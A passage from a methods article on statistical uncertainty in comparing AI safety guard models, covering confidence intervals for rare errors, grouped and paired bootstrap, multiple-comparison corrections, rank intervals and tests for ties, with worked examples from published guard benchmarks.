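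ECE needs more care because it adds up absolute gaps, so random variation pushes it upward. Suppose a guard reports 90% confidence on every item and is right exactly 90% of the time in the long run. Its true ECE is zero, but its measured ECE on 100 items averages about 2.4%. Bootstrap resampling of those items adds more random variation, which raises the average to about 3.4%. A bootstrap interval for a small ECE is therefore too high and can lie entirely above the true value.

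### When errors are rare

Redrawing items cannot produce an error that the test did not contain. If a guard catches all 100 harmful items in a test, every draw has a miss rate of zero, and the bootstrap interval is 0% to 0%. The standard formula gives the same interval because *p*(1 − *p*) is zero. But a guard that misses 3% of harmful items in the long run would still catch all 100 about one time in twenty.

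The Wilson interval fixes this by calculating the standard error from each possible true rate instead of the observed one. It contains every true rate that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors from the observed rate. With *z* = 1.96, its two ends are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

| Misses in 100 harmful items | Standard interval | Wilson interval |
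|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% |
| 2 | −0.7% to 4.7% | 0.6% to 7.0% |
| 10 | 4.1% to 15.9% | 5.5% to 17.4% |

Perfect scores on small sets are common in guard comparisons. In the 14-guard test by Harsh and colleagues, five guards caught all 154 StrongREJECT prompts, but their true miss rates could be as high as 2.4%. Several of the new attack categories in Young's test have only ten prompts, so a guard that caught all ten could still miss up to 28% of such attacks.

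The Wilson interval also works for F1 on sets with only harmful items, because F1 there equals 2*r* / (1 + *r*) for a recall of *r*. If a guard catches 90 of the 100 prompts in SimpleSafetyTests, the interval for its recall is 82.6% to 94.5%, so the interval for its F1 is 90.4% to 97.2%. Many of the F1 differences developers report on this set are smaller than the width of that F1 interval.

Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items, with known true accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 1, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. At 100 items, 95% intervals from the standard formula contained it only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also contained it less often than intended, while Wilson intervals were close to the intended rate even on very small tests.

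A simple Bayesian method did equally well. It first assumes that every true accuracy is equally likely, then updates that assumption with the observed counts. For F1, the tester adds one to each of the four outcome counts, uses the totals to draw many plausible sets of true shares from a Dirichlet distribution, and calculates F1 for each set. In the simulations, the resulting intervals had close to the intended coverage, while bootstrap intervals for F1 were too narrow. Adding one to each count makes no sense on a set with only harmful items, because false positives and true negatives cannot occur there.

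Bowyer and colleagues accept that the standard formula works for benchmarks with thousands of items, but they still argue for the alternatives because nobody can say in advance how many items are enough and the alternatives are just as easy to use. Their argument seems right for recall and false-alarm rates, which are often close to 0% or 100% and calculated from only a few hundred items. Young describes the bootstrap as robust even for accuracy near 0 or 1, but the zero-miss case is a counterexample. This error has little effect on Young's overall results, since every guard scored between 38% and 86% on 1,445 prompts.

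### What to draw together

The methods so far treat every item as independent, but test sets for guards often contain related items, such as a prompt and its translations, several paraphrases of one answer, or many requests in the same jailbreak template. A guard that fails on one of these is more likely to fail on the others, so ten related items provide less information than ten unrelated ones.

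To fix this, the tester draws whole groups in step 2 of the bootstrap. For counterfactual pairs, the tester draws whole pairs, along with any neutral edit of the same item. Yang and colleagues do this when they compare flip rates. They resample the items 1,000 times, and each time they calculate the flip rates for the edit of interest and the neutral edit on the same sample.

A formula from survey statistics gives the size of the effect. If every group has *m* items, and ρ is the correlation between a guard's results on two items in the same group, then the variance of the score grows by a factor of

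1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Suppose a multilingual test set has 100 prompts, each in ten languages, and ρ is 0.5. The factor is 5.5, so the 1,000 items give about as much information as 180 independent ones. The correct interval is 2.3 times as wide as the one that ignores the grouping.

The effect of grouping varies widely across real benchmarks. Miller compared standard errors with and without grouping for Anthropic models on three of them. The grouped standard error was 1.9 times as large on MGSM, which has the same maths questions in many languages, and three times as large on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text. It was only 1.1 times as large on RACE-H, another reading test.

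In *What Proves You Wrong*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had four language models write research proposals for 200 small groups of papers, and a fifth model compared the proposals two at a time. Each group gave six comparisons of the same four proposals. Drawing whole groups rather than single comparisons made the intervals moderately wider, by 11% to 27%. The ranking of the four models was the same in all 10,000 draws either way, because the gaps between them were large.

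Sometimes there is more than one sensible way to define a group. *SameFact* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on 300 pairs of situations. In each pair, an agent is about to take the same action, but one changed fact makes it safe in one situation and unsafe in the other. The paper's main intervals come from resampling whole pairs. Since many pairs share a template, it also resamples the 43 template families whole, then repeats the analysis with each family left out in turn. The main conclusions held in both checks. The larger grouping is the more cautious choice if there are enough groups to draw from.

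With few groups, even the grouped bootstrap gives intervals that are too narrow. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this with a small language model on maths problems. Many of the problems shared a template but had different names or numbers. Each test had 100 problems, and Qiu varied the number of templates they came from.

| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage, ignoring templates | Coverage, drawing whole templates |
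|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

All the intervals were meant to contain the true score 95% of the time. With ten templates, intervals that ignored the templates missed the true score about half the time. Drawing whole templates raised coverage to 85%, which was still too low because ten templates are too few to show how much templates differ. In the extreme case, a coding test with 40 tasks from a single software project, the grouped bootstrap had only one group to draw, and its intervals never contained the true score.

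Qiu's remedy is to estimate ρ from other data, such as earlier results on similar items, and multiply the ordinary standard error by √(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ). For the maths templates, ρ was 0.74 and each template had ten variants, so the multiplier is 2.77. This raises the standard error from about 3.4 points to 9.4, close to the 9.2 that Qiu measured. On tests with few groups, the correction brought coverage to between 93% and 98%. A guard developer who builds 1,000 attack prompts from ten jailbreak templates has a similar problem. Adding templates would improve the precision of the result far more than adding prompts per template.

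### Fixed datasets or new ones

When a comparison averages over several datasets, the tester can redraw only the items within each dataset or redraw the datasets as well. Redrawing only the items supports the claim that guard A would still lead if these same datasets had new items of the same kind. Redrawing the datasets as well supports the broader claim that A would also lead on other datasets like these.

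*Guarding with Judgment* (2026) takes the first approach. It averages results over nine public benchmarks and resamples items within each one, keeping items from the same source together. Its intervals therefore don't measure how results might differ on a benchmark outside those nine.

For the broader claim, a tester can draw datasets with replacement, then draw items within each one drawn. This usually gives much wider intervals, because the guard that scores higher often changes from one dataset to another. For example, on the six datasets compared earlier, ResponseGuard leads GuardReasoner-VL Eco by 2.6 and 0.9 points on two and trails by 0.4 to 2.0 points on the other four. Eco leads by 0.3 points on average when the datasets are weighted equally.

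A simple calculation treats those six differences as a sample. Their standard deviation is 1.8 points, so the standard error of the average is 0.7. With only six values, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.57 instead of 1.96, and the interval runs from a 2.2-point lead for Eco to a 1.5-point lead for ResponseGuard. The range would be similar even if every dataset had a million items, because the differences between datasets would remain.

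Most leaderboard readers want the broader claim, but the calculation behind it is less reliable. Six or nine datasets are very few to draw from, so the warning about few templates applies here too. The datasets are also not a random sample, since developers chose them because they were public and popular, and some come from the same research group. An interval from redrawing datasets is best read as a rough measure of how much the choice of datasets matters.

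Redrawing can also add variation that the real test would not have. Qiu showed this on 500 maths problems, split into 35 combinations of subject and difficulty. When each simulated test took all the problems from 12 of those combinations, ordinary intervals had 58% coverage. When every test had the same mix of subjects and difficulty levels, they had 99% coverage. If a guard benchmark always has 50 prompts for each harm category, for example, the tester should redraw 50 prompts within each category and keep the categories fixed.

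### Tuned thresholds and repeated runs

When a tester uses data to choose the threshold, the bootstrap should choose it again in every draw. Recall at a 1% false-alarm rate is the clearest example, because its threshold varies from sample to sample. A bootstrap that keeps the original threshold leaves out this variation, and its draws no longer have a false-alarm rate of 1%, so they don't measure recall at that rate. The same applies to a temperature or any other setting fitted to the data.

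Refitting the threshold in each draw does not remove the advantage of choosing it on the same items used to calculate the score. To remove that advantage, the tester has to split the items into two parts before any redrawing, so that copies of one item cannot end up in both. In each draw, the tester then picks the threshold on items redrawn from one part and calculates the score on items redrawn from the other.

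A threshold fixed before the test, such as a developer's default of 0.5, should stay fixed in every draw. The same applies when an operator wants to know how an installed guard performs at its current threshold.

Some guards can also give different verdicts on the same item from one run to the next, especially if they reason before answering. Young ran each prompt once per guard, with a little randomness in the output. Five of the guards ran again with their own prompt templates in a later test of seven templates, and their accuracy differed from the main results by 0.1 to 0.8 points. The randomness probably caused these differences, though small changes in the set-up could also have done so.

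Miller divides the variance of a score into two parts, one from the choice of items and one from randomness in the answers. Running every item *K* times and averaging the results for each item divides the second part by *K* and leaves the first unchanged. In Miller's example, where the chance of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1, two runs cut the total variance by a third, four runs cut it by half, and no number of runs could cut it by more than two thirds. Most guards are probably much more consistent than this, so repeated runs would reduce their variance less. A program that counts three runs of 1,000 prompts as 3,000 items will produce intervals that are too narrow, because repeated runs are not extra items.

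Miller advises against reducing a model's randomness just to get a steadier score, because this can change the model's behaviour and its average score. A guard test should use the randomness setting the operator will use.

### Two guards on the same items

Most comparisons run all guards on the same items, which makes differences between guards easier to measure than the guards' separate scores. Suppose two guards classify the same 1,000 items with these results:

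| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 800 | 65 | 865 |
| A wrong | 35 | 100 | 135 |
| Total | 835 | 165 | 1,000 |

Guard A is 86.5% accurate and guard B is 83.5% accurate, so A leads by 3 points. Both guards get 800 items right and 100 wrong, so the lead comes entirely from the other 100 items, of which A gets 65 right and B gets 35 right.

Let *d* be the share of items on which only one guard is right, here 0.10, and let δ be the difference in accuracy, here 0.03. The standard error of the difference is

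√((*d* − δ²) / *n*) = √(0.0991 / 1,000) = 0.00995

or about 1 point, so the 95% interval for A's lead is about 1.0 to 5.0 points.

A tester who ignored the pairing would combine the standard errors, 1.08 points for A and 1.17 for B, by adding their squares and taking the square root. This gives a standard error of 1.60 points for the difference and an interval from −0.1 to 6.1, which includes zero, so the same data would no longer show that A is better. The calculation would be correct if the guards had classified different sets of 1,000 items. It overstates the uncertainty here because the guards' results have a correlation of 0.61, since an item that is hard for one guard tends to be hard for the other. Two separate samples would need about 2,600 items each to measure the difference as precisely as the paired test does.

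To bootstrap the difference, the tester selects one set of items in each draw, scores both guards on it, and subtracts one score from the other. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of these differences are the ends of the interval, again about 1.0 to 5.0 in this example. This paired bootstrap also works for differences in F1, AUROC or recall at a fixed false-alarm rate. Drawing separate items for each guard would discard the pairing and give the wider interval.

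In *Guarding with Judgment*, the guard raised the nine-benchmark average from 72.20 with no guard to 78.89. The paired interval for the gain is 5.76 to 7.71 points. Treating the two published averages as independent would give an interval about 60% wider.

McNemar's test answers a narrower question, whether the difference could plausibly be due to chance. As *C2-Faith* (2026), a benchmark for language models that check reasoning, explains, the test uses only the items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If the guards were equally accurate, each of those items would be as likely to favour A as B, like a coin toss. With *b* items won by A and *c* won by B, the test statistic is

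(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (65 − 35)² / 100 = 9

If the guards were equally accurate, a value of 9 or more would have a probability of about 0.003. When few items separate the guards, the tester should calculate the coin-toss probability exactly. If A wins five items and B wins none, the probability of a result at least that one-sided is 0.06, and with six it is 0.03. No result with fewer than six such items can reach the usual 0.05 level.

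McNemar's test compares two guards' accuracy when run on all the items, their recall when run on only the harmful items, and their false-alarm rates when run on only the harmless ones. It can't compare F1 scores or estimate the size of a difference, so the paired interval is usually more informative. The test also assumes that items are independent. If they come in groups, the tester should instead use a bootstrap that draws the same whole groups for both guards.

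### Overlapping intervals

One guard's lead over another can be well supported even when their separate intervals overlap, though readers often compare guards by checking for overlap. In the 1,000-item example, A's lead is well supported, but its interval (84.4% to 88.6%) overlaps B's (81.2% to 85.8%) by more than a point.

Two such intervals stop overlapping only when the gap between the scores exceeds the sum of their margins, here 2.1 + 2.3 = 4.4 points. The margin for the difference is smaller even with separate samples (3.1 points), because the two scores are unlikely to have large sampling errors in opposite directions at once. When both guards are tested on the same items, it falls to 2.0 points. Someone comparing the separate intervals would therefore treat a gap between 2.0 and 4.4 points as a tie, while a paired comparison would find a difference.

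The confidence intervals of the two best guards in Young's test overlap, with Qwen3Guard-8B's starting at 83.4% and WildGuard-7B's ending at 84.8%. Yet McNemar's test gives a p-value below 0.001 for the difference between them. The published numbers also imply that the two guards made most of their errors on the same prompts. Qwen3Guard was right on about 36 more prompts than WildGuard, and a lead that small can only be so significant if the guards gave different verdicts on fewer than about 130 of the 1,445 prompts.

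If two guards' separate confidence intervals do not overlap, the difference between their scores is almost always statistically significant, because results on shared items are rarely negatively correlated.

A reader who has only the two accuracies can still work out the widest and narrowest possible intervals. In the example, A makes 135 errors and B makes 165. If they never erred on the same item, they would disagree on 300 items, and the interval for A's lead would be −0.4 to 6.4 points. If B also made every error that A made, they would disagree on only 30 items, and the interval would be 1.9 to 4.1 points. Developers could remove this uncertainty by publishing how many items each pair of guards disagreed on.

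The size of a lead is a poor guide to whether it is real. *OSGuard* (2026) tests models that check the actions of computer-using agents, and reports paired bootstrap intervals for differences in accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro Preview leads GPT 5.1 by 16.6 points, with a margin of 5.9 points either way. GPT 5.1 leads Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 3.1 points, but the margin is 6.2, so Claude could be anywhere from 3 points better to 9 points worse. The lead in the 1,000-item example is about the same size, but its margin is only 2.0 points.

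Miller makes the same point with two fictional models. The first leads by 2.5 points on 5,000 maths problems. The second leads by 3.1 points on 164 coding problems and by 2.7 points on 250 maths questions in ten languages. The second model wins more tests, and by larger margins, but only the first model's 2.5-point lead has a paired interval that excludes zero.

### How many items a comparison needs

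The formula for the paired interval also shows how large a test has to be. The small δ² term hardly matters, so the margin is about *z*√(*d*/*n*). Setting this equal to the gap δ that the tester wants to detect, and solving for *n*, gives

*n* ≈ *z*²*d* / δ²

With *d* = 10% and a gap of 3 points, this is 3.84 × 0.10 / 0.0009, or about 430 items.

A test of this size would find the difference only about half the time. The observed gap varies around the true gap of 3 points, and whenever it falls below 3 the interval includes zero. The chance that a test detects a real difference of a given size is its power, and researchers usually aim for 80%. Miller's sample-size formula adds a second constant for this, 0.84 for 80% power:

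*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × *d* / δ² = 7.85*d* / δ²

This doubles the requirement to about 870 items. The table gives the number of items for 80% power at several values of *d* and δ:

| True gap | Guards disagree on 5% | On 10% | On 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 440 | 870 | 1,740 |
| 2 points | 980 | 1,960 | 3,920 |
| 1 point | 3,920 | 7,850 | 15,700 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many items. Those items must be harmful when measuring recall and harmless when measuring the false-alarm rate. If two guards disagree on 10% of items, the smallest gap a tester can reliably detect is about 5.6 points in false-alarm rate with XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, and about 8.9 points in recall with the 100 prompts in SimpleSafetyTests. With grouped items, the tester multiplies *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. The tester should estimate ρ from the differences between the two guards, not from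 either guard's own results, because both guards may do badly on the same templates, and the difference between them may vary much less across templates.

A tester can find the disagreement rate before any labelling by running both guards on the messages and counting how often their verdicts differ. A guard has only two possible verdicts, so when two guards disagree, exactly one is right, and people need to label only those messages to compare the guards' accuracy. In the 1,000-item example, labelling the 100 disagreements would give the same 3-point lead and the same interval as labelling all 1,000 items. Each guard's own accuracy would remain unknown, but a developer choosing between the two could compare them on ten times as many messages with the same number of labels.

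### What resampling leaves out

The bootstrap measures one source of uncertainty, the choice of items. Several others can be larger, and redrawing the items does not reveal them:

- **Wrong labels.** Each item keeps its label in every draw, so errors in the labels stay in the result. More items would narrow the interval without moving it closer to the truth.
- **Leaked or familiar test data.** If a guard has trained on the test prompts or on very similar ones, every draw contains prompts that are unusually easy for it. Qwen3Guard-8B's interval is correct for Young's mix of prompts but lies far above its accuracy on the newly written ones.
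- **A different prompt template.** In the same study, ShieldGemma-2B's accuracy varied between templates by about four times the width of its interval. Nemotron Safety 8B's varied by 6.8 points, also more than the width of its interval.
- **A different training run.** Training the same guard again with another random seed would produce a slightly different model. *Guarding with Judgment* states that its intervals do not cover this. It matters little to someone choosing between two finished guards, but a great deal to a researcher who wants to show that one training method is better than another.

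The tester needs to check each of these separately by changing the labels, prompts, template or training seed and measuring the result. For templates, the tester can simply run both guards with several reasonable wordings and report the lead under each. If the leading guard changes with the wording, a narrow interval for any one wording is not a good reason to prefer either guard.

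## From pairwise differences to a ranking: supported, directional or tied

Sorting guards by score places every guard above or below every other one. With ten guards, that makes 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 claims about pairs, and the scores alone don't show which of these claims the data support. Ten equally good guards would also have a first and a last place, because every score varies by chance.

A list of guards sorted by score doesn't show whether the difference between any two of them is supported, directional or a tie. A difference is supported if its confidence interval, corrected for the number of comparisons, excludes zero. It is directional if one guard scores higher but the interval includes zero. Two guards are tied if the data rule out any difference large enough to matter.

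### Correcting for the number of comparisons

When two guards are equally good, a test at the usual 0.05 level gives a false positive 5% of the time. If all ten guards were equally good, 45 tests, one for each pair, would produce 2.25 false positives on average, and more than half of all ten-guard comparisons would contain at least one.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the 45 pairs needs a p-value of at most 0.05 / 45 ≈ 0.0011 to count as significant. The chance of any false finding is then at most 5%, because the chance that at least one of several events happens cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances.

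In the previous section's 1,000-item example, guard A led guard B by 3 points, and McNemar's test gave a p-value of about 0.003. If A and B are two of ten guards and the tester compares every pair, 0.003 is above the limit of 0.0011, so A's lead is only directional. If the tester named A in advance and compares it only with the other nine, the limit is 0.05 / 9 = 0.0056 and the lead is supported.

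The correction also widens confidence intervals. The multiplier for the margin of error rises from 1.96 to 2.77 for nine comparisons and 3.26 for 45. The interval for A's lead, 1.0 to 5.0 points without correction, becomes 0.2 to 5.8 points with nine comparisons and −0.2 to 6.2 with 45.

Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee and supports at least as many differences. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05 / 45, the next with 0.05 / 44, and so on, and stops at the first failure. A p-value of 0.003 can pass only once the limit has risen to 0.05 / 16, after at least 29 other pairs have passed, which can happen when most of the guards are far apart.

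The correction makes real differences harder to detect. If two guards disagree on 10% of items, detecting a 3-point gap with 80% power takes about 1,870 items with 45 comparisons, instead of 870 with one. Some leads are strong enough to remain supported without the extra items. Young's test also had ten guards, and Qwen3Guard-8B's lead over WildGuard (p < 0.001) remains significant after correction for all 45 pairs.

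The right number of comparisons depends on what the tester intends to claim. A developer choosing between two guards picked beforehand makes one comparison, however many others are on the leaderboard. A paper that compares its new guard with nine existing ones makes nine, provided the developers finalized the new guard before seeing these scores. A full ranking of ten guards requires 45 comparisons, and ranking them separately on seven datasets requires 315.

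### Naming the leader after seeing the scores

The limit for nine comparisons does not apply if the tester chooses the leader after seeing the scores. The top guard usually ranks first partly because it is good and partly by chance, so its score tends to be too high, which is called winner's bias.

Suppose ten guards have the same true accuracy, and any two of them disagree on 10% of 1,000 items. The highest score will typically be about 1.1 points above the average of the ten scores and the lowest about 1.1 points below it, so chance alone produces a gap of about 2.2 points between first and last place. With 40 guards, the highest score would be about 1.5 points above the average. This upward bias in the top score nearly disappears when one guard is far better than the rest, because that guard would come first without any luck.

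*Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement* (Mogstad, Romano and colleagues, 2020) examines an experiment that chose neighborhoods by estimated rank. The experiment, in Seattle and the surrounding county, helped low-income families move to areas with high upward mobility, which the researchers defined as the top third of census tracts by estimated mobility. Mogstad and colleagues found that these tracts did not have statistically higher mobility than the others. The families may still have moved to better areas, but the estimates were too noisy to show it.

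A tester can avoid the bias by choosing the leader on half of the items and measuring its lead on the other half, though this makes the estimate less precise. Intervals corrected for all 45 pairs are also valid for the leads, because the correction covers any pair the tester picks afterwards, but they do not correct the winner's own score. A developer who picks the top guard from a leaderboard should expect it to score somewhat lower on new items, even items of exactly the same kind.

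### Building a rank interval

Corrected intervals for the pairs can be turned into a range of possible places for each guard. Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues (2024), in *csranks*, present software for this in the statistics language R. The procedure, adapted here to guards tested on the same items, has five steps:

1. For every pair of guards, calculate the difference in score and its standard error, using a paired bootstrap.
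2. In each bootstrap draw, subtract each pair's observed difference from its difference in that draw, and divide by the standard error. Keep the largest result, ignoring signs.
3. Find the value *c* that 95% of these largest results do not exceed.
4. Give each pair the interval from its observed difference minus *c* standard errors to its observed difference plus *c* standard errors. The chance that all the intervals contain the true differences is about 95%.
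5. For each guard, count how many others the intervals show to be better and how many they show to be worse.

The two counts give the ends of the rank interval:

best possible place = 1 + number of guards shown to be better

worst possible place = number of guards − number of guards shown to be worse

The *csranks* software simulates step 2 from the guards' scores and a covariance matrix, which describes how the scores vary together, so it does not need the individual items. For ten guards whose differences are all equally precise, *c* is about 3.16, slightly below Bonferroni's 3.26. A tester who needs only one guard's rank can use just the nine pairs that include it, which lowers *c* and can narrow the interval.

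Mogstad and colleagues illustrate the method with five areas of the United States, ranked by upward mobility:

| Area | Estimate | Standard error | Rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linton | 0.608 | 0.014 | 1 |
| Gordon | 0.443 | 0.010 | 2 to 4 |
| Trenton | 0.433 | 0.010 | 2 to 4 |
| Jordan | 0.413 | 0.050 | 2 to 5 |
| Albany | 0.331 | 0.002 | 4 to 5 |

The intervals show that Linton is better than Trenton and Albany is worse. They do not separate Trenton from Gordon or Jordan, so Trenton ranks between 1 + 1 = 2 and 5 − 1 = 4. Albany has by far the most precise estimate, but its rank is still uncertain because Jordan's estimate is so imprecise. A guard's rank interval therefore also depends on how precisely the test measured its competitors.

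The example also shows why sorting guards into tiers can fail. The data show that Trenton is better than Albany, but they do not separate Jordan from either guard, which suggests putting all three in one tier.

A developer may only need a shortlist of guards that could be the best, meaning every guard whose interval includes first place. In the example, only Linton could be first, but four areas could be in the top two. Ruling a guard out of the top three requires showing that at least three others are better. *Differentially Private Statistical Inference for Rankings from Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) uses one-sided intervals for this kind of question, because the answer depends only on evidence that other entries are better.

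### Counting first places in bootstrap draws

A simpler method is to rerank the guards in every bootstrap draw and report how often each comes first, or the range that contains 95% of its ranks. This makes a ranking look too certain when guards have similar scores.

Bootstrap draws vary around the observed scores, which already include the luck of the original sample. Suppose two guards are equally good, but one happens to lead by one standard error. The draws centre on that lead, so that guard comes first in 84% of them. In one out of ten tests of two equally good guards, the leader would come first in at least 95% of the draws.

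Mogstad and colleagues show that rank intervals made this way can miss the true rank too often when there are more than two entries. They note that the PISA study, which compares school students across countries, has used such a method to report a "range of ranks". *An improvement of Tukey's HSD with application to ranking institutions* (2017) advises against bootstrap rank intervals altogether, because institutions tend to differ by small amounts. The differences between leading guards are often small too.

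One partial remedy is to draw fewer items than the test contains, which makes chance variation larger relative to the observed gaps. *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking* (2009) applies this method to a ranking of schools. When each draw used 35.5% of a school's data instead of all of it, the rank intervals became 58% longer on average. Unlike the intervals built from pairs, this method requires the tester to choose the size of the draws, and the result depends on that choice.

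### One leader and three unresolved places

*OSGuard* reports enough detail to work out rank intervals for four guards. Its test set has 324 actions proposed by computer-use agents. Each guard receives the user's instruction, the state of the screen and the proposed action, and classifies the action as allowed, unrelated to the task, or unsafe. Three of the guards are general-purpose models with a safety prompt. The fourth is DeAction, an existing guard system, run here on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

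The paper gives a paired bootstrap margin for each of the six pairs but mentions no correction for multiple comparisons. The corrected margins below use the Bonferroni multiplier for six comparisons, 2.64 instead of 1.96.

| Pair | Lead in accuracy, points | Published margin | Corrected margin | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview over GPT 5.1 | 16.6 | 5.9 | 7.9 | supported |
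| Gemini 3 Pro Preview over Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.7 | 5.2 | 7.0 | supported |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview over DeAction | 21.9 | 5.6 | 7.5 | supported |
| GPT 5.1 over Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.1 | 6.2 | 8.3 | directional |
| GPT 5.1 over DeAction | 5.3 | 7.1 | 9.6 | directional |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 over DeAction | 2.2 | 5.6 | 7.5 | directional |

Gemini is better than all three others, so its rank interval contains only first place. None of the other three is shown to be better than another, so each could rank anywhere from second to fourth. The result is the same for macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels. GPT 5.1's lead of 0.06 over DeAction on that metric is borderline against the published margin of 0.06, but smaller than the corrected margin of 0.08.

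The bootstrap resamples individual actions, but some come from the same computer task, so the margins may be too small. Gemini would still rank first even if this grouping doubled the variance, because its lead over GPT 5.1 would exceed the corrected margin of about 11 points.

The order of the other guards depends on the mix of actions as well as on chance. GPT 5.1 classified 205 actions correctly and Claude 195. On 105 actions from tasks that a model had designed to be unsafe, GPT 5.1 was 74.3% accurate and Claude 57.1%. On 112 actions that the user had not asked for, taken during ordinary tasks, GPT 5.1 was 45.5% accurate and Claude 66.1%. A test with more of these unrequested actions could put Claude ahead.

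GPT 5.1 was more accurate than Gemini (56.9% against 50.0%) on 58 actions from tasks with added hazards, such as a file that the agent could overwrite by mistake. The difference is only four actions, so it is weak evidence that GPT 5.1 is better on such tasks. Still, the overall result should not be taken as evidence that Gemini is better on every kind of action.

### Showing that two guards are tied

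A directional difference is sometimes reported as a tie, but the two guards may differ considerably. In *OSGuard*, for example, GPT 5.1 could be about 9 points more accurate than Claude. The test has not shown that either guard is better or that they are about equal.

To show that two guards are tied, the tester needs an equivalence margin, the largest difference that would not matter in the application. The tester should choose it before seeing the results. If the whole confidence interval lies within the margin, the data support a tie. With a margin of 2 points, the possible results include these:

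| Interval for A's lead, points | Is A shown to be better? | Are the guards tied? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 5.0 | yes | not shown |
| −1.0 to 5.0 | no | not shown |
| −1.2 to 1.6 | no | yes |
| 0.3 to 1.7 | yes | yes |

The last row is not a contradiction. A is better, but by too little to matter. Large tests often produce this result.

The usual procedure runs two tests, each at the 0.05 level, for whether A is worse than B by more than the margin and whether A is better by more than the margin. This is the same as checking whether a 90% interval, which uses a multiplier of 1.645, lies within the margin. For GPT 5.1 and Claude, the 90% interval is about −2.1 to 8.3 points, so calling them tied would require a willingness to ignore differences of up to about 8.3 points.

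Supporting a tie can take more items than finding a difference. If two guards are equally accurate and disagree on a share *d* of the items, the number needed for 80% power with a margin of *m* is

*n* ≈ (1.645 + 1.28)² × *d* / *m*² = 8.56*d* / *m*²

With *d* = 10%, a margin of 2 points takes about 2,140 items, and a margin of 1 point takes 8,560.

The margin should depend on the consequences of errors. If a service receives 10,000 harmful messages a month, a difference of 1 point in recall means 100 more missed messages a month. Recall and the false-alarm rate each need their own margin, because two models with the same accuracy can differ in whether they miss more harmful messages or flag more harmless ones.

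### When a directional lead can guide a choice

A developer often has to install a guard before the evidence is conclusive. If two guards cost the same, have acceptable false-alarm rates and are easy to swap later, the developer can reasonably choose the one with the higher score.

GPT 5.1's 3.1-point lead over Claude has a standard error of about 3.2 points. If the developer had no earlier reason to prefer either model, this result gives GPT 5.1 about an 84% chance of being more accurate on actions of this kind. On average, choosing GPT 5.1 would lose about 0.3 points of accuracy compared with choosing whichever model is actually better, and choosing Claude would lose about 3.4. These figures do not allow for winner's bias, so they would be too favourable to GPT 5.1 if the developer had picked it from a long list because of its score.

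The same lead would be a poor reason to replace a guard that already works, pay a higher price or accept slower responses. It would also be a poor basis for claiming in print that GPT 5.1 is the better guard, since readers would rely on that claim in applications with different trade-offs.

Several directional leads can combine into a supported one. Suppose a guard leads another by 1.5 standard errors on each of two unrelated test sets of similar size. Neither lead is supported alone, but the average lead is 2.1 standard errors above zero, which is enough to count as supported if this is the only comparison and it was planned in advance. The average is valid only if the tester includes every test set, not just those where the guard was ahead.

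### Stability across sample sizes and datasets

Some papers check a ranking by recomputing it on part of the data. *Safety-Flag* did this for its five main general-purpose models. It drew 50, 100 or 150 items from each benchmark, 200 times for each sample size, and compared the resulting rankings with the ranking from the full set of about 200 items per benchmark. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

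| Items per benchmark | Draws with the same macro-F1 order | Rank correlation, macro-F1 | Rank correlation, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 92% | 0.992 | 0.872 |
| 100 | 100% | 1.000 | 0.944 |
| 150 | 100% | 1.000 | 0.946 |

Agreement has to increase with the size of the draws, because larger draws reuse more of the full set; a draw of 150 items reuses three quarters of it. The row for 100 items is the most informative, because half-size draws vary around the full result about as much as a full test varies around the true score. When a tester draws *m* of *N* items without replacement, the variance of the score around the full result is proportional to 1/*m* − 1/*N*, which equals 1/*N* when *m* is half of *N*.

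The perfect agreement at 100 items is therefore good evidence that the macro-F1 order is not due to the choice of items. But the five models' scores range from 0.824 to 0.443, with no gap smaller than 0.03, while guards at the top of a leaderboard are often within a point of each other.

*Safety-Flag* does not report this check for the ranking of its four dedicated guards, and some of the gaps between them are small. ShieldGemma's false-alarm rate is 3.8% and Llama Guard 3's is 4.8%, a difference of about six harmless items out of 600, so ShieldGemma's lead is probably only directional.

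The paper also recomputed the rankings with each of the seven benchmarks left out in turn. The order of the five models by macro-F1 never changed, but the order by calibration error changed in five of the seven cases. In four of these the rank correlation was 0.90, meaning two neighbouring models swapped places. Without Aegis it was 0.70, meaning one model moved two places and two others moved one place each. OLMo-2-7B's first place on calibration seems the most sensitive to leaving out Aegis, since its calibration error was 3.9% on Aegis and between 9.6% and 44.6% on the other benchmarks.

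Leaving out each dataset in turn is a good way to check whether a ranking depends on any one of them. Passing this check is weaker evidence that the ranking would hold on a new dataset, because any two of the reduced tests share most of their items. Datasets from the same source should be left out together, since the one that remains could otherwise hide the effect of removing the other.

### Testing published guard rankings

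ResponseGuard's 0.17-point lead over GuardReasoner-VL Eco in weighted average F1 fails this check. Leaving out either SafeRLHF or BeaverTails would put Eco ahead.

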